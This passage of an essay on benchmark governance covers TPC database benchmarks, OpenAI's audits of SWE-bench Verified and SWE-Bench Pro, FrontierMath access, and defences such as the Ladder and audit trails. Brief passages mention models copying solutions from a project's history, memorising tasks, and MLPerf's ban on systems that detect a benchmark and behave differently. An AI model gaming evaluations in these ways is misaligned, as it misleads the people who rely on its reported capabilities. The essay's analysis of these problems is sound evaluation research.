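The first published results supported the opponents of TPC-B. The first TPC-A result was 33 transactions per second, at $25,500 for each transaction per second. The first TPC-B result, about a year later, was 103, at $4,167. Hardware progress and differences between the machines may explain part of the gap, but a buyer who compared the two results directly would have been badly misled. Customers and analysts never accepted TPC-B as widely as TPC-A, and vendors published less than half as many results on it.

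Members could also try to change a benchmark after its release. One database vendor repeatedly urged the TPC to relax a rule in TPC-C about how well a database must shield a transaction from others running at the same time. Weaker shielding takes less work, but Gray flew to San Diego in 1993 to argue that it would also allow incorrect results, and the council kept the rule. According to DeWitt and Levine, his authority on the subject decided the outcome, so the council might have chosen differently without him.

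*Database benchmarks* (Szárnyas, 2026) reports that some members join the Linked Data Benchmark Council, which writes tests for graph databases, to block changes that would put them at a disadvantage. Blocking changes can stop one company from manipulating a benchmark, but it can also preserve a bad rule that suits several companies.

The mainstream vendors wrote TPC-A and TPC-B and won on them, but neither benchmark tested complex queries, such as those a company uses to analyse its sales. DeWitt and Levine think that ten years of competition on these benchmarks let the vendors neglect such queries. Teradata, which specialised in them, came to dominate the market for very large data warehouses.

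### Licences that forbid publishing results

Instead of influencing a benchmark, a vendor can stop other people from publishing the results. In the early 1980s, David DeWitt and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin tested commercial databases on their own benchmark, and the results caused controversy. Every major vendor except IBM then added a licence term, known as the "DeWitt clause", that forbade customers to publish benchmark results without permission. Szárnyas dates the clause to 1982, although DeWitt describes the results as showing the state of the products in 1983.

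The clause left vendors as the main source of results, and DeWitt and Levine wrote in 2008 that the major vendors other than IBM still required permission to publish them. If an independent tester compares two databases on ten tasks and each wins five, the first vendor can permit publication of only the tasks it won. Readers then see a 5–0 result, even though every published measurement is correct.

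Vendors reasonably worry that an outsider can easily configure a database badly and publish an unfairly low figure. But vendors' own figures tended to be too high. Gray joked in 1991 that a salesman's performance figure was a guarantee that the product would never exceed it, and customers who repeated vendors' tests almost never matched the published results.

### OpenAI and SWE-bench

OpenAI has endorsed and then rejected two of the most widely used coding benchmarks within two years. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* ties OpenAI's interest in the original SWE-bench to its Preparedness Framework, a policy for judging whether a model is too dangerous to release. A faulty test could make a model look less capable than it was. For the Verified version, published in August 2024, OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500.

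SWE-bench Verified scores became standard in model announcements. On 23 February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting them. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks.

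The most common fault was a test that required a detail the task never mentioned. One task was to improve a program that draws diagrams of code. Its hidden tests tried to load a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct solution failed if it gave the function another name. Other tests checked for fixes that the task description left out.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 had trouble with, so it does not apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500. If all 82 were impossible to pass honestly and the rest were sound, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which would have left little room for real progress.

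OpenAI also looked for contamination. It gave GPT-5 the description, solution and tests for each task and had it question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some tasks or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the exact change to the code when given only a task's identification number. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the tasks in training, but it doesn't show how much each model's score gained or which company benefited most.

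OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, had built it with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI had found less contamination in it, and no model could reproduce a complete solution from memory. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, also chose Pro for its public dashboard, as its paper *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes.

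The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported an audit of 100 random tasks from Pro, carried out with help from Claude. Many tests barely checked the requested feature. One test required the wrong answer because Pro's makers had copied it from a project before its programmers fixed a bug. The post accepted OpenAI's criticism of Verified but urged people not to switch to Pro.

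On 8 July 2026 OpenAI reached a similar conclusion. For OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter examined all 731 tasks and flagged 286. The company then reviewed those 286 in two ways:

| Review | Method | Tasks judged broken | Share of all 731 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and a researcher | Agents ran tests and inspected the code several times, and a researcher made the final decision | 200 | 27.4% |
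| Software engineers | Five engineers judged each task before looking at the filter's analysis | 249 | 34.1% |

OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two. Some tests were too strict, others let incomplete work pass, and some prompts were vague or misleading. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example in which the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two.

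Models can pass some of the tasks judged broken. The best score on Pro had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks, but the agents left only 531 tasks unflagged and the engineers only 482. The leading model must therefore have passed at least 56 of the tasks the agents judged broken and at least 105 of those the engineers judged broken. It may have passed them because the tests were too easy, because it had guessed or remembered the hidden requirement, or because it had found the solution in the project's files.

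The true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%, since nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that OpenAI's filter cleared. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't reliably reveal tests that accept wrong answers. That may be why the LessWrong audit found lenient tests much more often than OpenAI did.

### The charge about timing

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro and did not name a replacement. Sina's *双标?! 刚被 Grok4.5 反超，OpenAI 立刻推翻自己曾经主推的 AI 编码基准* (2026), a digest of posts on X, reports that critics accused OpenAI of dropping the benchmark because a rival, Grok 4.5 from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, had just beaten OpenAI.

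The dates fit. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, the day of OpenAI's retraction. The scores also fit, at least as far as the critics went. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.5* (2026) lists these results on Pro:

| Model | Developer | Score on SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 80.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 69.2% |
| Grok 4.5 | SpaceXAI | 64.7% |
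| GLM 5.2 | Z.ai | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 58.6% |

SpaceXAI took its competitors' figures from their own publications or from leaderboards, so the scores do not come from a single experiment. But OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) also gives GPT-5.5's score as 58.6%, so SpaceXAI did not understate it.

That announcement also weakens the charge. In OpenAI's own table from April, GPT-5.5 trailed Claude Opus 4.7 by 5.7 points on Pro. So OpenAI had been behind on this benchmark for at least two and a half months, and Grok was only the latest model to pass it. The audit must also have begun before Grok's launch, because five engineers each reviewed 286 tasks, a total of 1,430 reviews.

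A broader version of the charge is harder to answer, because OpenAI could have chosen when to publish an audit it had already finished. According to The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests*, OpenAI released its next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, a day after the retraction. OpenAI had therefore given customers a reason to ignore a test on which its previous model came last of five, just before they would compare the new model with its rivals.

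Abandoning Pro could make a large difference to OpenAI's position. Artificial Analysis had replaced it with DeepSWE in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's history. Codex had scored only 31 on Artificial Analysis' run of Pro. After the switch, The Decoder reports, GPT-5.5 in Codex rose from 65 points to 76 on the index, overtaking Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, which had 73. Fable 5 still came first with 77.

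But the benchmark was faulty, whatever OpenAI's reasons for publishing the audit when it did. Artificial Analysis had rejected Pro three weeks before OpenAI did, for a different fault, and the LessWrong post had criticised it in February. OpenAI also had to admit that its own recommendation had been a mistake.

A company can gain an unfair advantage from accurate audits by choosing which benchmarks to audit. Suppose it leads on six of 12 benchmarks and trails on the other six, and three in each group have serious faults. If it audits only the six on which it trails and persuades people to drop the three faulty ones, it then leads on six of the remaining nine, even though every fault it reported was real. Nobody has shown that OpenAI chose its audits this way, and it had good reasons to check both Verified, which it had helped to create, and Pro, which it had recommended. Researchers could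 test for this kind of selection by checking how often developers audit benchmarks on which they lead.

### FrontierMath and early access

OpenAI's support for FrontierMath raised a different concern, because the company could see most of the questions. FrontierMath is a set of very hard, original mathematics problems that Epoch AI announced in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI said that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's support at about the same time, and some of the mathematicians who had written problems had not known about that support.

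Tamay Besiroglu, then an associate director of Epoch AI, said in January 2025 that Epoch AI's contract had prevented it from disclosing its partnership with OpenAI until around the launch of o3. He said that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder to be open with its contributors. OpenAI had access to a large part of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. Epoch AI then clarified that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems, and that Epoch AI would withhold the solutions to about 50 of them from OpenAI.

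Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used FrontierMath to guide o3's development and had downloaded the problems for testing long after fixing its training data. No public evidence contradicts him. But outsiders could not check his claims, and OpenAI could easily have made a written promise.

The public release of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the company may have used more computing power and a better harness in its December 2024 test, the two tests used different sets of problems, and the released model differed from the one it had announced.

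Epoch AI was more open about Tier 4, a later set of 50 harder problems. OpenAI paid for these too, and Epoch AI withheld 20 of them. OpenAI still advertises its scores on both sets. Its April 2026 announcement reported that GPT-5.5 led Claude Opus 4.7 by 51.7% to 43.8% on the original set and by 35.4% to 22.9% on Tier 4.

The withheld problems help show whether a developer gained an unfair advantage from seeing the solutions to the others. It probably did if its model does much better on the problems whose solutions it has seen and rivals' models do not. But few problems are withheld, so chance can also produce large gaps. For a model that solves about half of the original problems, it could easily produce a gap of 15 points between the 250 whose solutions the developer has seen and the 50 whose solutions it hasn't. On Tier 4, where GPT-5.5 solved about a third, the gap could be more than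 25 points. An advantage too small to detect from one model's scores could still put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic.

### Operators with other business

Many organisations that run leaderboards, such as Arena, also do business with the companies they rank. Scale AI has a closer tie, because Meta bought 49% of it in June 2025. OpenAI recommended, and later rejected, a Scale AI benchmark while its competitor Meta owned part of the company.

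Firms that sell training data have a conflict of interest when they write benchmarks. Their staff know what the test looks like, and their customers want to do well on it. Without seeing a test question, a customer might buy practice tasks in the same style, written by the same experts who wrote the test. The ranking would then partly reflect who had bought the data.

Vendors of finished products run benchmarks too. ClickHouse, a database vendor, designs and maintains ClickBench, a popular test of analytical databases. All 43 queries use one very wide table, so ClickBench does not test how well a database combines information from many tables. It can be useful to people with similar data, but ClickHouse chose what to include.

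When a database vendor maintains a benchmark, even a sensible improvement can look suspicious. DuckDB Labs, which develops a database, maintains a copy of a benchmark that the software company H2O.ai originally funded. Szárnyas, who also works for a database vendor, says the test becomes stale if the maintainers leave it alone, but people may accuse them of bias if they add new kinds of query. So far they have not changed the queries.

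An owner does not always favour itself. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, runs FrontierCode, and released a new version in October 2026 with larger tasks and stricter marking. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) compares six models on the old and new versions:

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% |
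| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% |

SWE-2, Cognition's own model, fell from third to last of the six. A company that wanted only to promote its model would be unlikely to have published this table. The size of the fall suggests that SWE-2 had suited the old version unusually well, perhaps because its developers had used that version as a guide. Cognition deserves credit for replacing it, but that doesn't guarantee its next redesign will be honest.

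### A model of influence

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, use a simple economic model to explain when a company will try to influence a benchmark. The company can spend effort ℓ on influencing the designers, which changes the weight ω of each test item:

ω = ω₀ + λℓa

Here ω₀ is the weight the item would otherwise have, λ is how easily the designers give way, and a indicates whether the item suits the company. The company chooses its effort to maximise:

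payoff = R(s) − C(q, b) − κ(ℓ)

In Esposito and Zhang's model, R(s) is a developer's reward for a benchmark score of s, and κ is the cost of influencing the benchmark's designers. C is the cost of two other ways to raise the score, improving the system (q) and optimising it for the benchmark alone (b). They conclude that a developer gains more from influencing the designers when more depends on the score and when the designers are easier to sway.

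The paper leaves the exact reward and costs open, so here is a made-up example. Suppose a company scores 80 on coding and 60 on science, and each subject starts with half the weight. If effort ℓ spent on influence moves weight λℓ from science to coding, the company's overall score rises from 70 to 70 + 20λℓ. If each point is worth r and the effort costs ℓ²/2, the company's best choice is ℓ = 20rλ.

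| Value of a point (r) | Ease of influence (λ) | Effort (ℓ) | Weight on coding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 55% | 71 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 2 | 60% | 72 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 74 |

The company's gain doubles from one point to two if each point is worth twice as much to it, but quadruples if designers are twice as easy to influence, because each unit of effort achieves more and the company also makes more effort. In this example, making designers twice as hard to influence is therefore better than halving what depends on the score.

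Esposito and Zhang expect companies to try to influence mainly which items a benchmark includes, rather than its numerical weights. They also mention when a benchmark is retired, so their model covers both the suspicion about SWE-Bench Pro and the argument over TPC-B.

The model assumes that only one company exerts influence, that the designers never push back, and that a company that is caught faces no penalty. Adding a rival can change the result completely. If a second company scores 60 on coding and 80 on science, it will push just as hard in the opposite direction, so the weights stay where they were and both companies have wasted their effort. Opposing interests among its members may have kept the TPC reasonably honest in a similar way. But this would not help a third company that was strong in translation and had no say in the weights.

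Esposito and Zhang use data on the pay of experts who write and mark difficult tasks, but do not estimate λ for any real benchmark. The model describes the incentive well, but it doesn't measure how often companies act on it.

### Why developers are involved anyway

The same paper explains why independent organisations struggle to replace the developers. Everyone who relies on a good benchmark benefits from it, but whoever builds it receives only a fraction of that benefit and so spends too little on its quality. Suppose spending an amount I on quality creates a benefit of 20√I for society. The best amount to spend is 100, but a builder who receives a fifth of the benefit will spend only 4.

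Costs are also rising, because models keep improving and few people can write questions that are still hard enough. Esposito and Zhang use data from micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI work, on more than 1,000 of its recruits. The premium over usual pay was about 28 percentage points higher for those who did the hardest quarter of tasks than for those who did the easiest quarter. micro1 profits from the demand for experts, but the finding is plausible.

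AI developers can afford to have experts review benchmark tasks. OpenAI's three reviews of SWE-bench tasks needed more than 7,000 individual expert judgements. By comparison, the Linked Data Benchmark Council had about €50,000 a year between 2019 and 2024, according to Szárnyas, and now has about €150,000. It was well funded only in its first three years, when the European Union contributed €2.7 million.

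Developers also know things that outsiders don't. Gray was Tandem's representative when he wrote the TPC's rules on keeping data correct, so excluding vendors' employees would have excluded him, though few people were better qualified. Tests based on those rules later exposed many faults in how databases recovered from crashes, including in mature products.

Access to the models can be just as valuable. OpenAI first suspected contamination in SWE-bench Verified when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not ask for. The model's private reasoning included a remark that the setting might have been added in a later version of the software. An outsider who saw only the finished code would have counted the task as solved.

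These are good reasons to let developers pay for benchmarks, suggest tasks and report faults, but much weaker reasons to let one developer see the answers before its rivals or to let a company decide whether to retire a test it is losing on. Gray's expertise was useful to the TPC because he had to persuade competitors who could have voted against him.

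## Safeguards and what each can stop

Competitors can object to a benchmark result only if they can see how a vendor produced it. The TPC therefore required vendors, from its first benchmark, to publish a Full Disclosure Report with every result. Rivals read these reports and soon began to complain, but the TPC had no procedure for investigating their complaints. Shanley compares this to making a citizen's arrest where there are no police or courts.

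### Disclosure, challenges and audits

In 1990 and 1991 the TPC gave its Technical Advisory Board the job of hearing challenges. Any company or member of the public may challenge a result. The board investigates and makes a recommendation, which the full council debates and votes on. If the council finds a significant breach, it immediately removes the result from the official list.

Challenges work well against vendors who skip a written requirement, because a rival's engineers know where to look and have a commercial reason to look. They don't work against a trick that the rules allow, such as Oracle's discrete transactions before Clause 0.2 took effect. They probably also wouldn't stop a trick that every vendor uses, since no vendor would want a ruling against it.

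Vendors could also mislead customers with results that nobody disputed. A vendor might, for example, correctly quote its own TPC-B speed beside a rival's TPC-A speed without mentioning that TPC-B was the easier test. By the spring of 1991 several companies were aggressively advertising their TPC results, and in June the council adopted a fair-use policy. The policy required advertisements to be accurate, include whatever readers needed to know, and avoid damaging the integrity of the results. The TPC has ordered companies to retract claims and has fined some for major violations. Shanley, who worked for the TPC, thinks the policy stopped blatant misuse, but concedes that many journalists, analysts and users thought it did not go far enough.

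Challenges also came too late, because by the time the council removed a result, the vendor had advertised it and its competitors had lost sales. After the dispute over Oracle, the TPC decided in late 1993 that a certified auditor must approve every result before the vendor submits or publicises it.

In the current audit process, as Szárnyas describes it, the company that wants the result commissions the audit, runs the test and writes the disclosure report. The auditor checks the results, and may repeat runs or add further tests, such as whether the data survive a crash. To catch databases that use stored plans for the benchmark's exact queries, the auditor replaces the table and column names in a query with meaningless strings. The stored plan then no longer matches the query, while a database that works out how to answer each query is unaffected. Evaluators could do something similar with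 AI coding tasks by renaming the functions in a project, which should lower the scores of models that have memorised the solution more than the scores of models that can work it out.

The vendor chooses and pays the auditor, so a strict auditor could lose business to a lenient one. The TPC reduces this risk by certifying who may audit.

Audits are also slow and expensive. Shanley says running TPC benchmarks costs some companies hundreds of thousands of dollars and others millions. At the Linked Data Benchmark Council, whose auditing follows the TPC's model, an audit usually takes three to four months, partly because some vendors start without having read the specification properly. The TPC released TPC-DS, a demanding test of data analysis, in 2011, and nobody completed an audited run until 2018. ClickBench has few rules and no audit. A fast database finishes it in under 20 minutes, and more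 than 75 systems have taken part. AI developers would be unlikely to wait four months for an auditor, since several of them launched competing models within days of each other in September 2026.

Even an audited result may not end an argument. In 2021 the data company Databricks set an audited record on TPC-DS, and its competitor Snowflake responded by claiming similar performance for the price.

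### MLPerf's two divisions

MLPerf, a set of benchmarks for the speed of AI hardware and software, deals with unequal conditions by splitting entries into two divisions. In the closed division, every company must use a model equivalent to the official reference version, so differences in speed should come from the hardware and software. In the open division, companies may use a different model or retrain the reference one, which allows new ideas but makes results harder to compare.

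Companies that submit MLPerf results review one another's entries before MLCommons, the consortium behind the benchmark, publishes them. Like the TPC's challenges, this relies on rivals to check results, but it happens earlier. MLPerf's rules also forbid systems from detecting that they are running a benchmark and behaving differently. In the training benchmarks, a company may adopt a rival's training settings during the review and resubmit, so it need not lose just because the rival had more resources for tuning.

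The closed division can still favour some systems, because its reference models suit some chips better than others. A chip designed for an unusual kind of model gets no credit for that there, even if every company follows the rules fairly. A leaderboard for language models could use the same arrangement to settle the dispute over harnesses, with one ranking in a common harness and another in which each developer brings its own. Readers would then know whether a score measures a model in the common harness or a model combined with its developer's harness.

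### An audit trail for the benchmark itself

The TPC's auditors check the vendor's work, but somebody also needs to check the benchmark. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, an article accepted by the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would have to publish these details with it:

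- how people reviewed the tasks, and which ones they removed
- any requirements that the tests check but the instructions leave out
- what the organisers did to keep the tasks out of training data
- how much uncertainty remains
- a second score on the cleaner part of the benchmark, if there is one

The second score could change the ranking. OpenAI's agents and researcher judged 200 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks broken, which left 531. Take two invented models:

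| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, all 731 tasks | 450 (61.6%) | 440 (60.2%) |
| Passed, 200 broken tasks | 60 | 20 |
| Passed, 531 other tasks | 390 (73.4%) | 420 (79.1%) |

A leads on the full benchmark only because it passed more of the broken tasks. Nobody can make this calculation for real models because, as Ganhotra points out, OpenAI published its overall findings for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but not its verdict on each task.

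Ganhotra wants the same standard for developers' private benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported 73.1% on a test called Expert-SWE (Internal), up from 68.5% for GPT-5.4. It gave no scores for other companies' models and no information about the tasks, so outsiders can't tell whether the test is good.

An audit trail is one of the few safeguards that can expose a badly designed benchmark, but it doesn't prevent anyone from publishing one, and it helps only people who read it. OpenAI and Anthropic mention possible memorisation in notes to some of their coding scores, but still advertise those scores. Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who reorganises a team after seeing "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation. That director probably wouldn't read an appendix, so the second score needs to appear beside the first.

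### Hidden tests

Organisers can keep a test set secret and run the models themselves, so that developers can't train on the answers. This is the most direct protection against contamination, but it is hard to maintain. An evaluator who tests a commercial model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep them. Secrecy also doesn't stop a developer from training a model on similar questions.

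Keeping a benchmark private also requires people to trust whoever holds it. Wohnig and colleagues warn that the curator of a private benchmark alone controls who may take it, which tasks it contains and how to score them. For instance, most people could not see FrontierMath's problems, but OpenAI could see many of them. A curator could also choose secret tasks that suit one company, which outsiders would find much harder to detect than in a public benchmark.

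Secrecy may also encourage developers to train for needs the evaluator doesn't know about. *Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, considers an evaluator that wants models to be good at everything society needs but doesn't know all of those needs. Suppose the evaluator has tests only for mathematics and coding, while the developer knows that customers also need translation. If the evaluator publishes its list of tests, a developer that cares only about its score will ignore translation. If the evaluator draws tasks at random from a secret list, the developer may suspect that translation is on it and train for that too.

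Truong and colleagues prove that no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best result for society if the evaluator's knowledge is incomplete. If the test is instead a single secret task drawn at random, the developer does best to prepare for every task it thinks might appear, in proportion to its likelihood. Secret random testing therefore works best if the developer knows what society needs and believes that the evaluator knows it too. A developer that correctly guesses how little the evaluator knows can still specialise.

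One task would give a very unreliable score, so the evaluator has to use more. If a model passes half of all tasks, a random sample of 25 gives a score with a standard error of 10 points, and a sample of 400 reduces this to 2.5. But every task also gives the developer information about what the evaluator tests. Truong and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the resulting harm to society, which grows in proportion to:

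kt / (kt + N)

k is the number of tasks in each round, t is the number of rounds and N is the number of possible tasks. With 10,000 possible tasks and weekly tests for a year, the limit reaches about 12% of its maximum if each test has 25 tasks, and 68% if each has 400. Using more tasks per test makes the leaderboard more accurate, but it also lets developers learn faster what to specialise in.

### Replacing the questions

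Replacing questions regularly makes memorised answers useless, but developers can still specialise in what the benchmark tests if the new questions are of the same kind. This is the problem Truong and colleagues describe. A developer can learn that a benchmark always tests algebra without knowing next month's algebra questions. The evaluator also has to find out what the benchmark leaves out, for example from users' complaints, and add it. In simulations based on questions from MMLU-Pro, the harm from specialisation kept growing when the evaluator never corrected the mix of tasks. When the evaluator did correct it, the harm rose at first and then fell. Correcting the mix faster also let the evaluator reveal more tasks in each round.

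The worst combination in these simulations was to reveal many tasks and correct the mix slowly, as many benchmarks do. Adding tests takes a lot of effort. Truong and colleagues note that HELM added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. Their model also assumes that the evaluator acts in society's interest, and they accept that private benchmarks can make evaluators less accountable.

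Wohnig and colleagues propose PeerBench, a system that combines secrecy with later checks. In each round, the organisers would retire a fixed fraction of the questions. They could publish the retired questions but would never use a published question for a new score. Outsiders could then check the published questions for errors or bias, but only after those questions had affected a ranking.

Replacing questions also makes scores harder to compare over time. If organisers replace the oldest fifth of the questions every month, the June test has no questions in common with the January test. Organisers who can't rerun every older model have to estimate how much harder the new questions are.

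### Limits on submissions

Even if the answers stay secret, a developer can learn from its scores. The simplest response is to limit the number of attempts. In the earlier example of Arena variants that differ in quality, a limit of three variants instead of 27 would cut the developer's expected gain from 42 points to about 18. That reduction would include some of the lasting gain, which Arena's "provisional" label did not reduce.

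A limit on entries per developer works only if the organisers know who is behind each entry, because a developer could otherwise enter under several names. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) studies the related problem of producers who enter many versions of a model to improve their ranking.

Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, limits how often people may submit. It also splits the hidden test data into two parts, one for scoring the public leaderboard during the competition and one for deciding the final ranking. This protects the final result, but the public leaderboard can still become badly wrong.

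*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that requires no knowledge of the subject. Suppose each question has two possible answers. The attacker submits many sets of random guesses, keeps the sets that score above 50%, and answers each question with the majority vote of those sets. Each kept set matches the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden answers and 400 random submissions, the combined entry should score about 57% on the public leaderboard, though its accuracy on new questions would still be 50%.

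Rounding the scores gives little protection. Blum and Hardt's proof that the attack works still holds when the organisers of such a competition round every score to the nearest 1.6 percentage points.

### How the Ladder works

The Ladder gives participants less feedback. Blum and Hardt write it in terms of errors, but it works the same way with scores. The organisers choose a margin η and then follow these steps for each participant:

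1. Set the participant's published best score to minus infinity, so that the first submission always counts as an improvement.
2. Calculate the new submission's score on the hidden test.
3. If it exceeds the published best by more than η, round it to the nearest multiple of η and publish it as the new best.
4. Otherwise, show the old best again.
5. Return to step 2 for the next submission.

Suppose the margin is one point and a participant's published best is 70. Submissions scoring 65 and 70.8 both get the reply "70". A submission scoring 71.4 gets the reply "71", and the participant then needs more than 72 to see another change.

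An attacker who submits random guesses therefore learns almost nothing from most of them, because the attacker can no longer tell which sets scored above 50%, only which ones beat the previous best. Records become rarer as the best score rises. Even without a margin, only six or seven of 400 random submissions would be expected to set a record, which is far too few for the majority vote to gain much.

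The margin also limits what a more skilful attacker can learn. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the margin is 0.1, the published best can rise only about ten times, however many submissions the participant makes. The replies reveal only when those rises happened and what the new scores were. By the formula in Blum and Hardt's proof, about 180 bits are enough to record this for 1,000 submissions. An ordinary leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers can return any of 4,001 scores for each submission, which is about 12 bits each, or 12,000 bits for 1,000 submissions.

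Blum and Hardt use this to prove a limit on how far the leaderboard can be wrong. A participant's next submission may depend on every earlier reply, which normally makes the error hard to calculate. But only a limited number of reply histories are possible, so a given strategy can produce only a limited number of submissions. Blum and Hardt list all these submissions in advance and apply a standard formula for the chance that any submission's score is far from its true value.

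Let k be the number of submissions and n the number of hidden test items. Ignoring constant factors, the largest error in the published best score is:

ordinary leaderboard, under the attack: at least √(k/n)

Ladder, whatever the participant does: at most (log(kn)/n)^(1/3)

With 4,000 hidden items, increasing submissions from 100 to 10,000 multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's error by ten, at least until the attacker's score approaches 100%. The Ladder's error limit rises by only about 11%. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can guarantee an error below about √(log k / n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of hidden items. This is lower than the Ladder's limit, so a better method may be possible.

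A margin of ten points would be useless in a close competition, so Blum and Hardt also offer a version that calculates the margin from the submissions. It publishes a new score only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. On a benchmark with 4,000 items, if exactly one of the two submissions is right on 10% of the items, the margin is about half a point. With 500 items and 20%, it is two points, or ten items. A real improvement of one point would usually stay hidden on the smaller benchmark. Developers would dislike that, but ranking models by such small differences gives readers little reliable information anyway.

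Blum and Hardt tested this version against the majority-vote attack, which they had adapted to work better against the Ladder. The ordinary leaderboard soon became badly wrong, while the Ladder's error stayed within what chance would produce. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition on photo quality. The Ladder changed only a few places in the top ten, and the differences were not statistically significant. This suggests the method does little harm to honest participants, but the competition had seen little overfitting for the Ladder to prevent.

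Ordinary reuse of test sets has done less damage than theory might suggest. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) notes that when researchers replicated well-used test sets with new data, models mostly kept their order. One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers who check only whether their latest model is clearly better than their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder. But *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* also cites an experiment in which one model, deliberately tuned on the test data, climbed into the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how the body handles drugs.

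The basic Ladder requires organisers to know which submissions come from the same participant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so someone with ten accounts would force the organisers to collect ten times as much. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant, which avoids the problem.

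The Ladder doesn't help on benchmarks with public answers, because a developer can download a benchmark such as SWE-bench Verified, test a thousand versions of a model on its own computers and announce the best score. The Ladder also doesn't correct for a developer choosing a variant that Arena's voters really do prefer.

### Deciding before the results are known

These technical protections limit participants, but a designer who has seen the results can still add or drop tasks or change the scoring. The obvious remedy is to fix and publish these choices before running any model. In SWE-fficiency, raising one floor in the scoring formula moved Claude Opus 4.5 from first place to third. Announcing the formula beforehand would at least show that the designers had not picked it to suit the results.

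Organisers can also commit to secret tasks, as PeerBench would. Before the test, they publish a hash of the questions and answers, which is a short code that changes completely if anyone alters a single character. Afterwards, they reveal some of the questions and answers, and anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the organisers did not change those after seeing the results. Wohnig and colleagues want the revealed questions to be chosen at random, so that the organisers can't show only the good ones.

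But a designer may know which models will win before seeing the results. Google's models were relatively strong in science and Anthropic's in coding, so a designer who knew this could favour Google by committing months in advance to mostly science questions. The designer could also test the tasks privately on several models before committing. Advance commitment therefore prevents changes made in response to official results, but not a choice that was biased from the start.

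It can also preserve mistakes. If experts find after a test that an official answer is wrong, the organisers should correct it. They could announce in advance how they will look for errors and who will decide on corrections, and publish scores with and without the corrections.

Another approach is to publish rankings under several reasonable designs. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) tested how much this might reveal by repeatedly drawing sets of 1,000 questions from a larger collection in four ways: at random, balanced by subject, or matched to the mix of topics in one of two well-known tests, MixEval and Chatbot Arena. The leaderboard could look much the same overall while individual models changed places, and in some comparisons the order of two models reversed.

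The five-task example with systems A, B and C shows what readers would gain:

| Ranking method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Median | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Rivals beaten | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Mean without task 1 | 2nd | 1st | 3rd |

A designer who published only one of the four rows could make any of the three systems the winner by choosing the right row. Readers who see all four rows can tell that no system clearly wins, but that B never comes last.

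Somebody still has to decide which designs are reasonable. A biased designer could publish four designs that all favour the same company, though competitors could prevent this if each were allowed to add one. Publishing several rankings also makes selective advertising easier, since A, B and C could each truthfully claim first place. A fair-use policy like the TPC's could require them to mention the other results. Where organisers want a single ranking, they can at least choose a method of combining scores that is harder to manipulate, as Gordienko and colleagues recommend.

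### Designing for developers who respond

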